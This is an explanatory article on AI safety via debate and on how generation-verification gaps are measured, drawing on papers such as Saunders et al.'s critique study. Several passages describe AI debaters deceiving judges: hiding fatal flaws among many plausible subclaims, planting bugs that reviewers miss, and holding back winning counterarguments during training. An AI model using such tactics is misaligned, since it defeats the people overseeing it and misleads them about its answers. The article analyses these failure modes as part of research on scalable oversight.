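# Do language models judge answers better than they produce them? The measured gaps and what they show about AI safety via debate

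## What debate assumes about judging and answering

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions that are too hard for their human supervisors. Two AI systems argue about the answer to a question, a person reads the exchange and names a winner, and the winner earns the reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei set out the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while at OpenAI. Debate is a form of scalable oversight, which means helping people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot check unaided.

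Ordinary training from human feedback works poorly on such questions. A person rates the model's outputs, and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. If the person overlooks a bug in a program, training rewards the bug along with the rest of the code. Debate adds a second AI system to look for the bug, which helps only if finding and checking a flaw is easier than producing a good answer. In Filan's interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike, who then co-led OpenAI's team for aligning superhuman systems, called this principle the core of many oversight ideas. Researchers dispute how widely it holds.

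### How a debate runs

Suppose a model has written a change to a large program, and its supervisor has no time to read thousands of lines. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) work through a case of this kind in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One debater, the coder, submits the change and defends it as correct. The other, the reviewer, argues that it is faulty and claims that one function returns the wrong value on a particular input. The coder traces the function through that input step by step and arrives at the right value. The reviewer disputes one step, a call to an outside library, claiming that the library does not behave that way. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the production machines run a different version from the documented one. The judge can then decide by looking up the version number, without having read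 the program.

The judge's verdict is the training signal. The game is zero-sum, and reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to repeat the moves that won. Both debaters can be copies of one model, which keeps them evenly matched as they improve. In the general form of the game, each debater states its own answer at the start, and the two may agree, so the rules don't force either one to defend a false answer. The hope is that after enough rounds, the only reliable way to win is to open with an answer that has no flaw for the opponent to expose. After training, the model can answer without debating. Irving and colleagues also expect human time to be scarce, and suggest training another model to predict the judge's verdicts. This assumes that judging a debate takes less ability than taking part in one.

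A short exchange can stand in for a very long argument because it follows a single branch. The clearest example in the 2018 paper is counting the primes below some huge number. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, which together fix the count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too. Bob names that half, Alice splits it again, and so on. For a range of about a trillion numbers, forty halvings lead to a single number, which the judge tests for primality. The judge can catch a false total with some addition and subtraction and that one small test, provided Bob names a half with a wrong count every time.

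### From one claim to four conditions

The debate proposal rests on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They add that whether this is true in any given setting is an empirical question. Eight years later, *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) still gives the claim as the central theoretical insight behind debate.

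The 2018 paper's evidence was slight. The judge was a small image classifier that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. With randomly chosen pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. In the debate version, two debaters took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false digit that it had to declare in advance. The honest debater won 88.9% of the time. But the debaters could not misreport a pixel's value, the experimenters gave the honest debater the right answer, and both debaters chose their moves by searching ahead with full access to the judge. The result is therefore evidence about whether opponents can pick useful evidence for a weak judge, but it has little bearing on whether a model can find the mistake in reasoning or code that another model produced.

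"Refuting a lie" in fact covers several abilities, and a debater or judge could have some of them without the others. For debate to work as intended, four conditions have to hold:

1. A model can tell that an answer is flawed.
2. It can state the flaw.
3. A weaker judge, who could not have answered the question, can check the stated flaw.
4. All of this still holds when an equally able opponent made the answer in order to win.

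In the software case, condition 1 requires only that the reviewer return "faulty" more often for code with a bug than for code without one, and a bare yes or no is enough. A model in this role is a verifier, and the model that wrote the code is the generator. The condition may not hold when the two are copies of each other, since whatever weakness produced the bug may also hide it. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), an OpenAI study of models that criticise summaries, acknowledges this doubt, since a model that understood its errors could perhaps have avoided them, but argues that recognising an error is easier than avoiding it. This argument has some force when a long program contains a bug, because the coder must get every line right and the reviewer needs to find only one wrong line. It is weaker when the program is correct, because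 the reviewer has to rule out a bug anywhere to pass it with confidence.

The reviewer then has to turn its verdict of "faulty" into a critique that states a specific flaw in words, such as that this function returns the wrong value on this input. Condition 2 can fail while condition 1 holds. Saunders and colleagues point out that people can tell a cat from a dog at a glance but struggle to explain why a certain photograph of a cat does not show a dog. They add that a verifier might reach a correct verdict without finding a flaw, by recognising an author's writing style and guessing that this author makes more mistakes than others. Similarly, a reviewer that marks code as faulty because it looks hurried could be right quite often but would have no specific flaw to show the judge.

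Condition 3, which concerns the human judge, looks easy to meet here because the dispute comes down to a version number. Leike told Filan that people are notoriously bad at finding bugs but can readily confirm one that a critique points out. He also reported preliminary experiments in which people who could not program tried to find problems in code with AI assistance but did not even know what to ask. Some overlap in knowledge seems necessary. Irving and colleagues test their intuition on a harder case, a proof thousands of pages long in a field the judge has never studied. The debaters would have to narrow their disagreement to one inference so simple that the judge can check its logic without understanding its terms. Irving and colleagues expect this to leave readers uneasy, and they offer no evidence that people can do it.

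The judge also has to reject false charges, because an honest coder loses the debate if the judge believes a confident critique of a bug that does not exist. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, suggest that debate may correct a judge's errors above a certain level of judging ability and amplify them below it, though they present this only as an intuition. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution* makes the more pessimistic argument that a judge may be unable to tell the truth from a sophisticated lie when the judge can follow neither.

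### When the answer comes from an opponent

So far the bug could have been an accident. In a debate, the coder is rewarded for winning, so training favours bugs that the reviewer misses and defences whose flaws the judge cannot find. Condition 4 adds this incentive, which makes the other three conditions harder to meet. Equal ability matters because a much stronger coder could lie in ways that the reviewer cannot refute. Using one model for both roles makes them equally able, but it also gives them the same blind spots.

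The best-known failure of this kind comes from *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020), in which people debated physics problems. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. The debater starts with an answer that may be false, picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, argues that the subclaim supports the answer, and repeats this many times. Either the debater ends up defending something true, or enough plausible false subclaims accumulate to support the false answer. Neither side knows which subclaims are false, so the honest debater can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere, which a dishonest debater could also say about a long honest argument.

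Their simplest illustration uses a 2,048-bit number built to be hard to factor. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors, because there are none below some value X and none above it. The honest debater can prove that the number is composite, so one of the two statements must be false, but anyone who could reliably tell which one could also factor the number. Barnes and Christiano do not think this trick would defeat debate, since a judge might notice how different the two arguments look, but they saw no such difference in the physics debates. In the software case, the coder might justify the change with a thousand small claims about its parts. The reviewer could have good reason to think one of them is false but be unable to say which. Condition 1 would hold, but condition 2 would fail because of how the coder built the argument.

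Length alone can also mislead the judge. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes misleading arguments that take so long to refute that the judge loses patience and relies on a first impression.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond by changing the rules so that the critic no longer has to name the flaw. One debater breaks the argument into subclaims, the other assigns each a probability, and the first must then point to a probability that is wrong. If neither can locate the flaw, the argument fails. The protocol also rejects some correct arguments, those whose conclusion would flip if the probabilities of the subclaims moved slightly. The current version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) notes that the guarantees hold only on average and under a weaker notion of equilibrium than earlier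 protocols used. The new rules therefore ease condition 2 for a restricted class of arguments, but they still need a judge who can settle the final subclaim.

A debater might also not use the abilities it has. A reviewer, for example, could meet all four conditions and still leave a bug unmentioned. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) ask what a developer would have to show before relying on debate to keep an AI research system honest. Besides sound human judgements and a protocol without untraceable flaws, they require evidence that the model does not hold back winning counterarguments during training. They do not know how to obtain that evidence.

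### The analogy with P and NP

Much of the confidence that judging is easier than answering comes from computer science. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input. NP is the class for which a computer can check a proposed proof of "yes" that quickly. A completed sudoku grid, for example, is quick to check but can be slow to find. Most computer scientists believe that NP is larger than P, though nobody has proved it. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a fast algorithm H and consider which problems it can decide as rounds of debate are added. If H answers a question q directly, it can solve the problems in P. If a model proposes an answer x and H only checks it, the formula is ∃x. H(q, x), meaning "there is an x that H accepts", and the class is NP. If an opponent may raise an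 objection y, the formula becomes ∃x ∀y. H(q, x, y), meaning "there is an answer that H accepts whatever the objection". If the number of rounds can grow polynomially, the class becomes PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

Irving and colleagues call these arguments "analogies only", and there are good reasons to treat them that way. The PSPACE result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge follows a flawless procedure. With limited power, Bob in the prime-counting debate may be able to tell that the total is wrong but not which half is wrong. The size of the gap also varies from one problem to another. Saunders and colleagues observe that computing a hash, a short scrambled fingerprint of a file, may show no gap, while recovering the file from its hash may show a large one. In addition, P and NP classify problems,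 whereas judging and answering are skills that a particular model learns from particular data. If a question has one right answer, a program that can compute it can also check a proposed answer by comparing the two, but a trained model may solve a problem and then accept a wrong solution to it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) therefore argues that learning should be at the centre of any investigation into scalable oversight. Finally, an essay or a research plan has no counterpart to the completed grid.

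### What a gap measurement can reach

That leaves experiments, which usually measure the generation-verification gap, or how much a set of answers improves after a verifier filters it. A typical study draws answers from a generator, has a verifier accept or reject them, and scores the outcome against an answer key. This tests only condition 1, because the verifier never has to say what is wrong and the study relies on an answer key where debate would rely on a judge. Some studies also ask the model for written critiques, which tests condition 2 as well if someone checks whether the critiques name real flaws.

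Condition 3 requires a judge who is less capable than the debaters, which is hard to arrange. In 2018 most AI systems were weaker than people, so Irving and colleagues proposed showing the debaters material that the judge could not see, giving them more knowledge in place of greater ability. Many later debate experiments followed that design. Buhl and colleagues report that, as of 2025, the gains in accuracy had not carried over to set-ups where the debaters had little or no extra information, which suggests that hidden material is a poor substitute for a difference in ability. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) calls for a difference in several capabilities at once, and records each judge's accuracy before the debate to see which judges already knew the answer.

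Gap measurements seldom test condition 4, because the answers they use usually come from a model that was meant to answer correctly. The flaws in those answers are accidental, and a verifier that catches them may do much worse on flaws that training has favored because they go unnoticed. Leike described to Filan a test that would come closer. Researchers would have a model plant subtle flaws in good answers, train a copy of the model to tell the flawed versions from the originals, and count how often the model's written critiques mention the flaw. If the critiques mention nearly every flaw that the trained copy detects, a similar model could hardly hide a flaw it had introduced itself. This inference assumes that training enables the copy to use all the information the model contains about the flaw.

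## How the gap is measured, and why studies seem to disagree

Two research teams can study the same model, answers and verdicts, and one can report that judging is harder than answering while the other reports that judging helps. Both can be right if they computed different quantities. Most measures come from four counts: the right answers a verifier accepts, the right answers it rejects, the wrong answers it accepts and the wrong answers it rejects.

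### One set of verdicts, three results

Suppose a generator gets 90% of answers right (its accuracy, p = 0.90), and its verifier accepts 95% of the right answers (the true positive rate, t = 0.95) and 60% of the wrong ones (the false positive rate, f = 0.60). Out of 1,000 answers, the verifier accepts 855 right ones and 60 wrong ones, and rejects 45 right ones and 40 wrong ones.

Verification accuracy is the share of verdicts that are correct:

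verification accuracy = p·t + (1 − p)·(1 − f)

This comes to 89.5%, just below the generator's 90%, so a study that compares the two numbers would conclude that the model judges slightly worse than it answers. But the comparison sets an odd standard, because a verifier that accepts every answer would also score 90%. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) makes this point with the same figures. The half-point shortfall therefore means only that the verifier rejected more right answers (45) than wrong ones (40).

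Balanced accuracy takes away the reward for always saying yes. It averages the verifier's success on right answers with its success on wrong ones:

balanced accuracy = (t + (1 − f)) / 2

Balanced accuracy in the example is 67.5%, compared with 50% for a verifier that ignores the answer. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recommend it as the main measure for choosing AI judges, and show that it ranks judges in the same order as Youden's J, an older statistic from diagnostic testing equal to t − f. They describe two judges looking for safety violations in 1,000 responses, 8.3% of which were violations. One judge caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the harmless responses, and the other caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second judge had higher plain accuracy (90% to 85%), but the first had higher balanced accuracy (81% to 75%).

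A third measure looks at what the verifier does for the answers that survive it. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, define verifier gain as the share of accepted answers that are right, known as precision, minus the share of all answers that are right:

verifier gain = p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f) − p

Of the 915 accepted answers, 855 (93.4%) are right, so the verifier gain is 3.4 points. The gain is positive whenever t is larger than f, meaning the verifier accepts a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones. Verification accuracy exceeds the generator's accuracy only if the verifier rejects a greater number of wrong answers than right ones, which is a much stricter requirement when most answers are right. This verifier meets only the first requirement, so the same 1,000 verdicts support both "verification is harder than solving" and "verification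 helps".

A debate would also depend on the rejected answers. If the verifier argued that each answer it rejected was wrong, 45 of its 85 arguments would be false, and the judge would have to recognize them as false. The gain can be positive even when most rejections are wrong.

Lu and colleagues chose their measure because it predicts how much a system improves when it keeps drawing answers until the verifier accepts one. They checked the prediction on 144 generator-verifier pairs, allowing up to ten draws per question, and it correlated more strongly with the actual improvement at ten draws than at three. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the exact limit for a single question. If the system submits one of the accepted answers at random, the chance that it is right equals the verifier's precision times the chance that the verifier accepts any answer. Drawing more answers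 raises only the second factor, so the chance of submitting a right answer can't exceed the verifier's precision.

### Averaging over questions

The generation-verification gap in the sense used by Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, is also a before-and-after difference:

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

In this formula, f is the generator and J is its average score. û_g is the score that verifier g gives each answer, and w turns that score into a weight, which is 1 or 0 if the verifier only keeps or discards answers. The paper's example has five answers to one question about babysitting wages. Three are right, so accuracy is 60%. The verifier keeps three answers, two of them right, so accuracy rises to 66.7% and the gap is 6.7 points.

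This equals verifier gain for a single question, but the two can differ over many questions, because Song and colleagues filter the answers to each question separately and then average, while precision pools the accepted answers to all questions. Suppose half the questions are easy, with 90% of answers right, and half are hard, with 10% right. A verifier that accepts every answer to an easy question and rejects every answer to a hard one has a pooled balanced accuracy of 90% and a verifier gain of 40 points. But it can't distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question, so filtering doesn't improve the answers to any question. In a debate, its signal that a question looks hard would not identify a flaw in the opponent's answer.

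How much this matters in practice varies. The inflation is modest on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software repair tasks. Iyengar reports that a verifier scores a right solution above a wrong one 79% of the time when the comparison mixes tasks, and 75% of the time within a task.

Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, for a reason that the 90% generator makes plain. It leaves only 10 points to gain, and a generator at 99% would leave one, so the absolute gap has to shrink as generators improve. The relative gap divides by the room that was left:

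relative gap = average over questions of (accuracy after filtering − accuracy before) / (1 − accuracy before)

In the babysitting example, 6.7 of a possible 40 points is a relative gap of about 17%. If the 1,000 answers in the main example all belonged to one question, the relative gap would be 34%, which sounds much larger than 3.4 points. Because the relative gap is averaged over questions, it can also differ from the share of the overall shortfall that filtering closes. If filtering lifts accuracy from 90% to 100% on one question and leaves it at 10% on another, overall accuracy rises by 5 of a possible 50 points, or 10%. The relative gap is 50%, the average of 100% for the first question and 0% for the second.

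### Opposite quantities under one name

Some papers use "generation-verification gap" for something that shrinks when verification improves. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, draw K answers per question and let a verifier pick one. Their gap, called the selection gap here to keep the two apart, is:

selection gap = Pass@K − success rate

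Pass@K, also known as coverage, is the share of questions with at least one right answer among the K answers, and the success rate is the share for which the verifier picks a right one. A perfect verifier has a selection gap of zero, but it has the largest gap the answers allow under Song and colleagues' definition. "Shrinking the gap" in the title therefore means improving verification, which would widen the gap under their definition.

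If the success rate stands in for accuracy after filtering, the verifier's gain over a single draw plus what it missed, the selection gap, equals coverage minus the accuracy of a single draw. Iyengar gives figures for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on the MATH benchmark of competition problems. A single draw is right about 27% of the time. Majority voting, which submits the most frequent answer, reaches about 43%, and coverage reaches 98%. Selection has therefore gained 16 points and missed 55. One paper could report the 16 points as the gap and another the 55, and the larger number would be the worse result for verification. The selection gap also depends on the number of draws. Coverage for the same model is only 61% at ten draws, so the gap widens with further sampling even if the verifier stays equally good.

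Other studies never filter anything and compare two kinds of question instead. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, ask a model "What is the capital of France?" and, separately, "Is Paris the capital of France?". To allow for a model that always gives the likelier verdict, they subtract the score which that strategy would earn. If α is the share of false candidates, the corrected score is:

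corrected verification score = verification accuracy − max(α, 1 − α)

When 10% of the candidates are false, the verifier has to beat 90%. The verifier in the main example would score −0.5 points and look useless, even though its filtering helps. Davidson and colleagues also distinguish three kinds of gap that often go by the same name: recognising a fact, checking the solution to a computational problem, and preferring better writing. Evidence for one kind may not apply to the others. A debate about a research plan would probably involve all three.

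*Hard2Verify* (2025) evaluates mathematical solutions step by step. It compares the share of steps a model got right with the share on which the model's verdict agreed with human annotators. Accepting every step would make the two shares equal. A higher verification rate is therefore informative when most steps are right, but when most are wrong, a model could also achieve it by rejecting every step.

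### Picking the best of N

Instead of accepting or rejecting, a verifier can rank. In best-of-N, it keeps the highest-ranked of N answers to one question. *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (2024) scores a model's generation on one of its answers chosen at random and its discrimination on the answer that the model picks from the same set, so the difference has the same meaning as the gap of Song and colleagues. Saunders and colleagues use a win rate: how often people prefer the picked answer to an ordinary one from the same generator. With no selection the win rate is 50%, and its ceiling is:

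maximum win rate = 1 − 1/(2N)

The ceiling assumes that the ordinary answer is one of the same N. With probability 1/N it is itself the best, and the tie counts as half a win. Otherwise, the best answer beats it. For N = 2, this gives a ceiling of 75%. If the ordinary answer is freshly drawn instead, the ceiling is N/(N + 1), or two thirds for N = 2. A win rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of answer the picked one was compared with.

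Ties lower the maximum win rate further. Saunders and colleagues note that when answers are either right or wrong, the win rate is (1 + A − p)/2, where A is the accuracy of the picked answers and p is the generator's accuracy. If the generator had an independent 90% chance of being right each time it answered any question, a perfect verifier choosing between two answers would raise accuracy to 99% but win only 54.5% of comparisons. The verifier from the main example, choosing at random when its two verdicts agree, would win about 51.6%. Comparing that figure with 75% instead of 54.5% would make the verifier look much worse than it is.

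Saunders and colleagues preferred best-of-N to accuracy because it did not require them to adjust for generators that make flawed answers at different rates, and because it gives a model no credit for noticing that a question is hard. Its drawback for debate is that it shows that a verifier can find the better of two answers, but both may be wrong.

### What moves the numbers

Changing only the share of wrong answers can reverse a result. In the table, one verifier with fixed rates (t = 0.95, f = 0.60) checks answers from three generators. The last column treats all the answers as if they were to one question.

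| Generator's accuracy | Verification accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy after filtering | Verifier gain | Share of the remaining room gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89.5% | 67.5% | 93.4% | 3.4 points | 34% |
| 50% | 67.5% | 67.5% | 61.3% | 11.3 points | 23% |
| 10% | 45.5% | 67.5% | 15.0% | 5.0 points | 6% |

With the weakest generator, which answers 10% of questions correctly, this verifier judges 45.5% of answers correctly, so it seems far better at judging than the generator is at answering. But 85% of the answers it accepts are wrong. Of these measures, only balanced accuracy stays the same as the generator's accuracy changes. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests models that look for faulty references in papers, shows how often a model's flags can be wrong when flaws are rare. If 2% of references are faulty, only 4% of the references that GPT-5.1 flags are actually faulty.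 The ranking of the tools does not change with the share of faulty references, so a benchmark can identify the best critic but give little indication of how often the flaws it reports would be real.

The table assumes that the verifier's error rates stay fixed, but a real verifier's would change because some wrong answers are much harder to reject than others. Davidson and colleagues give an extreme example: "The capital of France is Banana" is easier to reject than "The capital of France is London". An experimenter who writes the wrong answers can therefore make the verifier look almost as good as desired. When a model supplies the wrong answers, their difficulty depends on the model. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) used four right and four wrong answers per problem where possible, and still found that errors from strong generators were harder to detect than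 errors from weak ones. Balanced accuracy corrects for the number of wrong answers but not for how hard they are to detect. Differences in difficulty are the more worrying distortion for debate, where the wrong answers come from an opponent as able as the critic. Adding judges may not help much, since Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, fooled at least six of eight AI judges.

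The measured gap depends on how the prompt asks for a verdict. Song and colleagues tried several formats. In one, the model labels an answer "Correct" or "Incorrect", and the probability of "Correct" serves as the score. In others, it reasons first and then gives a verdict or a score from 1 to 10. Some medium-sized models, including Llama-3 8B, showed no positive gap with the bare label in some tests, whereas prompts that asked for reasoning gave positive gaps in all medium and large models. For Qwen-1.5 7B, verdicts on the same answers correlated at only 0.18 to 0.39 between formats. A gap near zero may therefore result from a poor prompt. The gaps may also be overstated, because Song and colleagues report each format at the cut-off that worked best for it.

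Missing verdicts cause a smaller version of the same problem. Lu and colleagues discard outputs without a clearly marked answer, and Zhou and colleagues count an invalid verdict as half an acceptance. *VerifierBench* (2026), which tests programs that models write to check AI agents' work, gives an invalid verdict no credit. A model that often runs out of space before finishing its reasoning would score quite differently under the three rules.

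Studies also differ in how much computation they use for checking. Saad-Falcon and colleagues combine up to 33 judges and scoring models to check the answers of one generator, and they note that beating majority voting can take 10 to 128 times as much computation per question. The gap they measure therefore partly reflects the extra computation used for checking. A fair comparison would let the generator use the same amount of computation to draw more answers or think for longer. *When To Solve, When To Verify (2025)* makes this comparison for a small Llama model and finds that checking becomes worthwhile as total computation grows, with the best number of solutions rising faster than the best number of checks. Song and colleagues may instead understate the gap, since they ran only one check per answer because of cost and say that several would be ideal.

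Iyengar shows that taking the majority of several verdicts lowers precision when it multiplies the acceptance rate of wrong answers by more than that of right answers. AI judges met this condition on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Lu and colleagues suspect that reasoning models gain little from a separate check because they already check themselves while answering.

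### Which measure bears on which condition

The first condition of debate is that a model can tell when an answer is flawed. Balanced accuracy comes closest to measuring this, provided that the right and wrong answers address the same questions and the wrong ones come from a capable generator. Studies should also report the false positive rate, because it shows the share of flawed answers the model would accept. Verifier gain and the relative gap are better measures of whether filtering answers is worth doing.

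None of these numbers measures whether the model can state the flaw, which is the second condition. Saunders and colleagues' critique-discrimination gap comes closest. It compares how well a model's yes-or-no judgements and its written critiques select good answers.

The third condition needs a measure of the judge. *Justified or Just Convincing?* uses a similar measure, which it calls balanced verifiability. A rater first judges an answer alone and then judges it again with a justification. The score averages the rater's final accuracy over four groups, defined by whether the answer was correct and whether the rater's first judgment was correct. This keeps a rater from scoring higher just by agreeing with a usually correct model or by judging easy answers. But the justification only supports the answer, whereas a debate judge also has to weigh an opponent's critique. The measure also doesn't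 require the rater to be weaker than the model.

*VerifierBench* comes closest to meeting the fourth condition because it reports a separate false positive rate for attack cases, averaged over tasks. But a benchmark of attacks on checking programs differs considerably from an opponent that keeps adapting to a particular judge through training. No single measure described here captures a weaker judge facing a motivated opponent. To do that, a study would have to report the balanced accuracy of judges who could not have answered the questions themselves, after reading an exchange about answers that an equally able debater had chosen in order to win.

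## Written critiques compared with yes-or-no judgements

A model that can tell an answer is flawed may still be unable to state the flaw. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues ran the first experiment that scored producing, judging and criticising answers on one scale, which made it possible to measure how much the critiques leave out.

### Three abilities in one model

The main task was topic-based summarisation, in which the model summarises one aspect of a passage. Labellers working for OpenAI wrote more than 6,000 questions about more than 2,000 short stories, encyclopaedia entries and web articles. One passage is a story about a quiet king who does all the work himself, and the question is about its setting. The model answered that the story is set in a medieval kingdom. The critique is that the answer should mention the video game setting, which a reader can confirm from the passage's last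 words, "Minecraft Steve".

Saunders and colleagues trained a single model to write summaries, say whether a summary had any flaw, critique it, and say whether a given critique was valid and helpful. The model learned by imitating the labellers, without reinforcement learning. They trained the tasks together so that the model could use what it learned as a generator when acting as a critic. The same model writes the critiques and gives the verdicts, so if its critiques fall short of its verdicts, the reason can't be that a weaker model wrote them. They trained five models of differing ability this way. Ranking the models by size alone would have been unfair because they had learned from different data, so the researchers ranked them by loss, a measure of how badly each model predicted the labellers' work.

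Four synthetic tasks had exact answers and critiques that a simple program could check. On these tasks, each model trained on 100,000 problems with correct solutions, then on 100,000 yes-or-no judgements of answers, half of which were wrong, and 50,000 critiques of the wrong answers. The answers being judged came from the model's own first version, so each model learned to criticise a different set of mistakes. This makes trends across models harder to interpret on the synthetic tasks than on the summaries, where all five models learned from the same data.

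The score for each ability is the quality of an answer. For generation, the score is the average quality of a single answer. For discrimination, the model draws two answers and keeps the one it rates as less likely to be flawed when asked for a yes-or-no judgement. For critique, the model must criticise both answers, even if one is perfect. A person then rates the severity of the flaw each critique points out, with invalid critiques rated lowest, and the answer with the less severe flaw is kept. On the synthetic tasks, the program rates the critiques instead.

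The critique-discrimination gap is the quality of the answers picked by verdict minus the quality of those picked by critique. A positive gap suggests that the model has information about which answer is worse but does not put it into its critiques. The gap bears directly on the second condition of debate, that a model can state the flaw it detects, because the verdicts give a rough measure of how much the model noticed. A count of valid critiques could not test that condition, since a low count might mean only that the model had not noticed the flaws.

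### Verdicts won on summaries, critiques on addition

Choosing answers by yes-or-no judgements or by written critiques gave better answers than plain generation, except where a model could not do the task at all. Which method worked better depended on the task.

| Task | What the model produces | What a critique states | Which picked better answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic-based summary | A summary of one aspect of a passage | An omission, an error or unclear writing | Verdicts |
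| 3-SAT | True-or-false values that satisfy every clause of a logical formula | A clause that the values fail to satisfy | Verdicts |
| Addition | The sum of two six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value | Critiques |
| Alphabetize | A list of words in alphabetical order | A missing or extra word, or two neighbours in the wrong order | Critiques |
| RACE | Answers to multiple-choice questions about a passage | A question with a wrong answer, and the right answer | Critiques |

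On summaries, the only one of these tasks without an answer key, stronger models gave better verdicts and wrote better critiques, but the critiques lagged behind the verdicts by about the same amount from the weakest model to the strongest. On most of the synthetic tasks the gap may have shrunk as models improved, while on RACE it grew. Saunders and colleagues conclude that the gap depends on the task and that it is unclear whether anyone can close it in general.

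A model can do better at writing critiques than at giving verdicts, even though stating a flaw presumably requires detecting it. According to the paper's appendix, this is possible because a person or program checks each critique, so the critic can propose a flaw it has little confidence in without being penalized if the flaw isn't there. In effect, the critic can search for flaws with the help of a check against the truth, which the model doesn't have when it gives a verdict.

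Some simple arithmetic shows how much this help is worth. Suppose one of the two answers is right and the other wrong. Let c be the chance that the checker accepts the critique of the wrong answer, and e the chance that it accepts the critique of the right one. If a coin toss settles ties, then:

chance of keeping the right answer = (1 + c − e) / 2

A perfect checker never accepts a critique of a right answer, so e is zero. A critic that finds 60% of the flaws then keeps the right answer 80% of the time, and yes-or-no judgements would have to rank 80% of such pairs correctly to match it. If the checker were a person who accepted 30% of the false critiques, the same critic would keep the right answer only 65% of the time. Guessing also works better when there are few possible flaws. An answer to two RACE questions with four options each allows only six critiques, so a blind guess would identify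 a single error one time in six.

The results on 3-SAT and summaries are therefore stronger evidence than the others. On those two tasks the critic had the same help and still did worse than the verdict. Saunders and colleagues suspect that verdicts would also have done better on addition, alphabetizing and RACE if a model had checked the critiques, but they did not test this. They expect the verdict's advantage to fade in very large models, which should find it easy to predict whether a person would accept a critique. Critiques could then do better than verdicts, because writing out a flaw may help the model reason or because the critic uses more computation.

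In a debate, the critic's advantage is legitimate because the judge is there to check critiques. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a common security vulnerability that no one has discovered yet. A model trained on human labels of secure and insecure code would not learn to flag it, because the labellers would have marked it as safe. A critic might still point it out if another model can predict that a person could verify it once shown. Critiques could therefore reveal vulnerabilities that the labels missed, but only if the model can explain them.

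People picked better answers after reading eight critiques of each than after reading only the one the model rated most helpful, which in turn worked better than a random critique. Even eight critiques seemed to work less well than the model's yes-or-no verdict. More worryingly, choosing among eight answers by their critiques was possibly worse than choosing among four, although four worked better than two. The results are noisy, but a decline would make sense because a larger pool is more likely to contain a bad answer whose flaw the critic misses. Training a generator against the critic would apply the same selection much more strongly.

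The appendix also tests the shortest form of debate, in which one side gives an answer, the other gives a critique, and the answer stands unless the judge finds the critique helpful. A model's helpfulness rating replaced the judge. The test used pairs of summaries, one honest and one written to mislead. Generating more critiques and keeping the one rated most helpful made it easier to pick the honest summary, but accuracy seemed to level off below that of the plain verdict. Saunders and colleagues infer that a simple two-step debate would not work as well on this task as ordinary training from human feedback. They caution against generalising, because the helpfulness rating may favour trivial critiques over severe ones, and because the labellers' mistakes on this easy task may have been careless ones, which average out in training. Debate should help more where people make the same mistake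 every time.

### Critiques as help for human readers

Some human labellers also saw the same model's critiques. Six labellers worked on each question, and each saw one of three summaries, either alone or with eight critiques that they could adopt or edit. The model wrote one summary, and a person wrote the other two, one honestly and one while trying to hide a serious flaw.

Labellers who saw critiques found about 50% more flaws. They found at least one flaw in 78% of the model's summaries with critiques, compared with 54% without them, and their average rating of those summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. The extra flaws were mostly minor, but labellers also found more of the major ones.

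Some of these extra flaws might not have been real, because a labeller who sees eight suggestions may accept some bad ones. To check, Saunders and colleagues had the people who wrote the misleading summaries record the flaw they had hidden and then look for it among the other labellers' critiques. Labellers with help found it 45% of the time and those without help found it 27% of the time, each with an error of about five percentage points. These writers accepted 71% of the critiques from labellers with help and 73% of those from labellers without. With help, labellers therefore found more real flaws without noticeably lowering the share of valid critiques.

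This is encouraging evidence for the third condition of debate, that a weaker judge can check a stated flaw, but it comes from an easy case. The labellers could read the passage and write such summaries themselves. Even with help they missed more than half of the hidden flaws, and the people who hid them had not practised against the critic. Results were weaker in an earlier version of the experiment, where labellers had to choose the better of two answers, as a debate judge must. Critiques written by people improved their accuracy, but the gains from the model's critiques were too small to distinguish from noise.

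### What the labellers could not settle

The summaries had no answer key, so the labellers' opinions served as the truth, even though the assistance experiment had shown how much labellers miss. Two labellers agreed about 75% of the time on which of two summaries was better. They agreed no more often on which of two critiques was more helpful, which is a problem for a method that relies on critiques being easier to judge than answers. Checking whether one critique is true may be easier than ranking two, but Saunders and colleagues warn that a misleading critique of a good answer may look the same as a good critique of a poor one. That would raise e in the formula above.

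They also doubt that critiques are always easier to evaluate than answers. A question about how to solve climate change may lead to complex economic questions, which may depend on predictions about the effects of climate change. On matters of taste, labellers may disagree about what counts as a flaw, and no answer could satisfy all of them.

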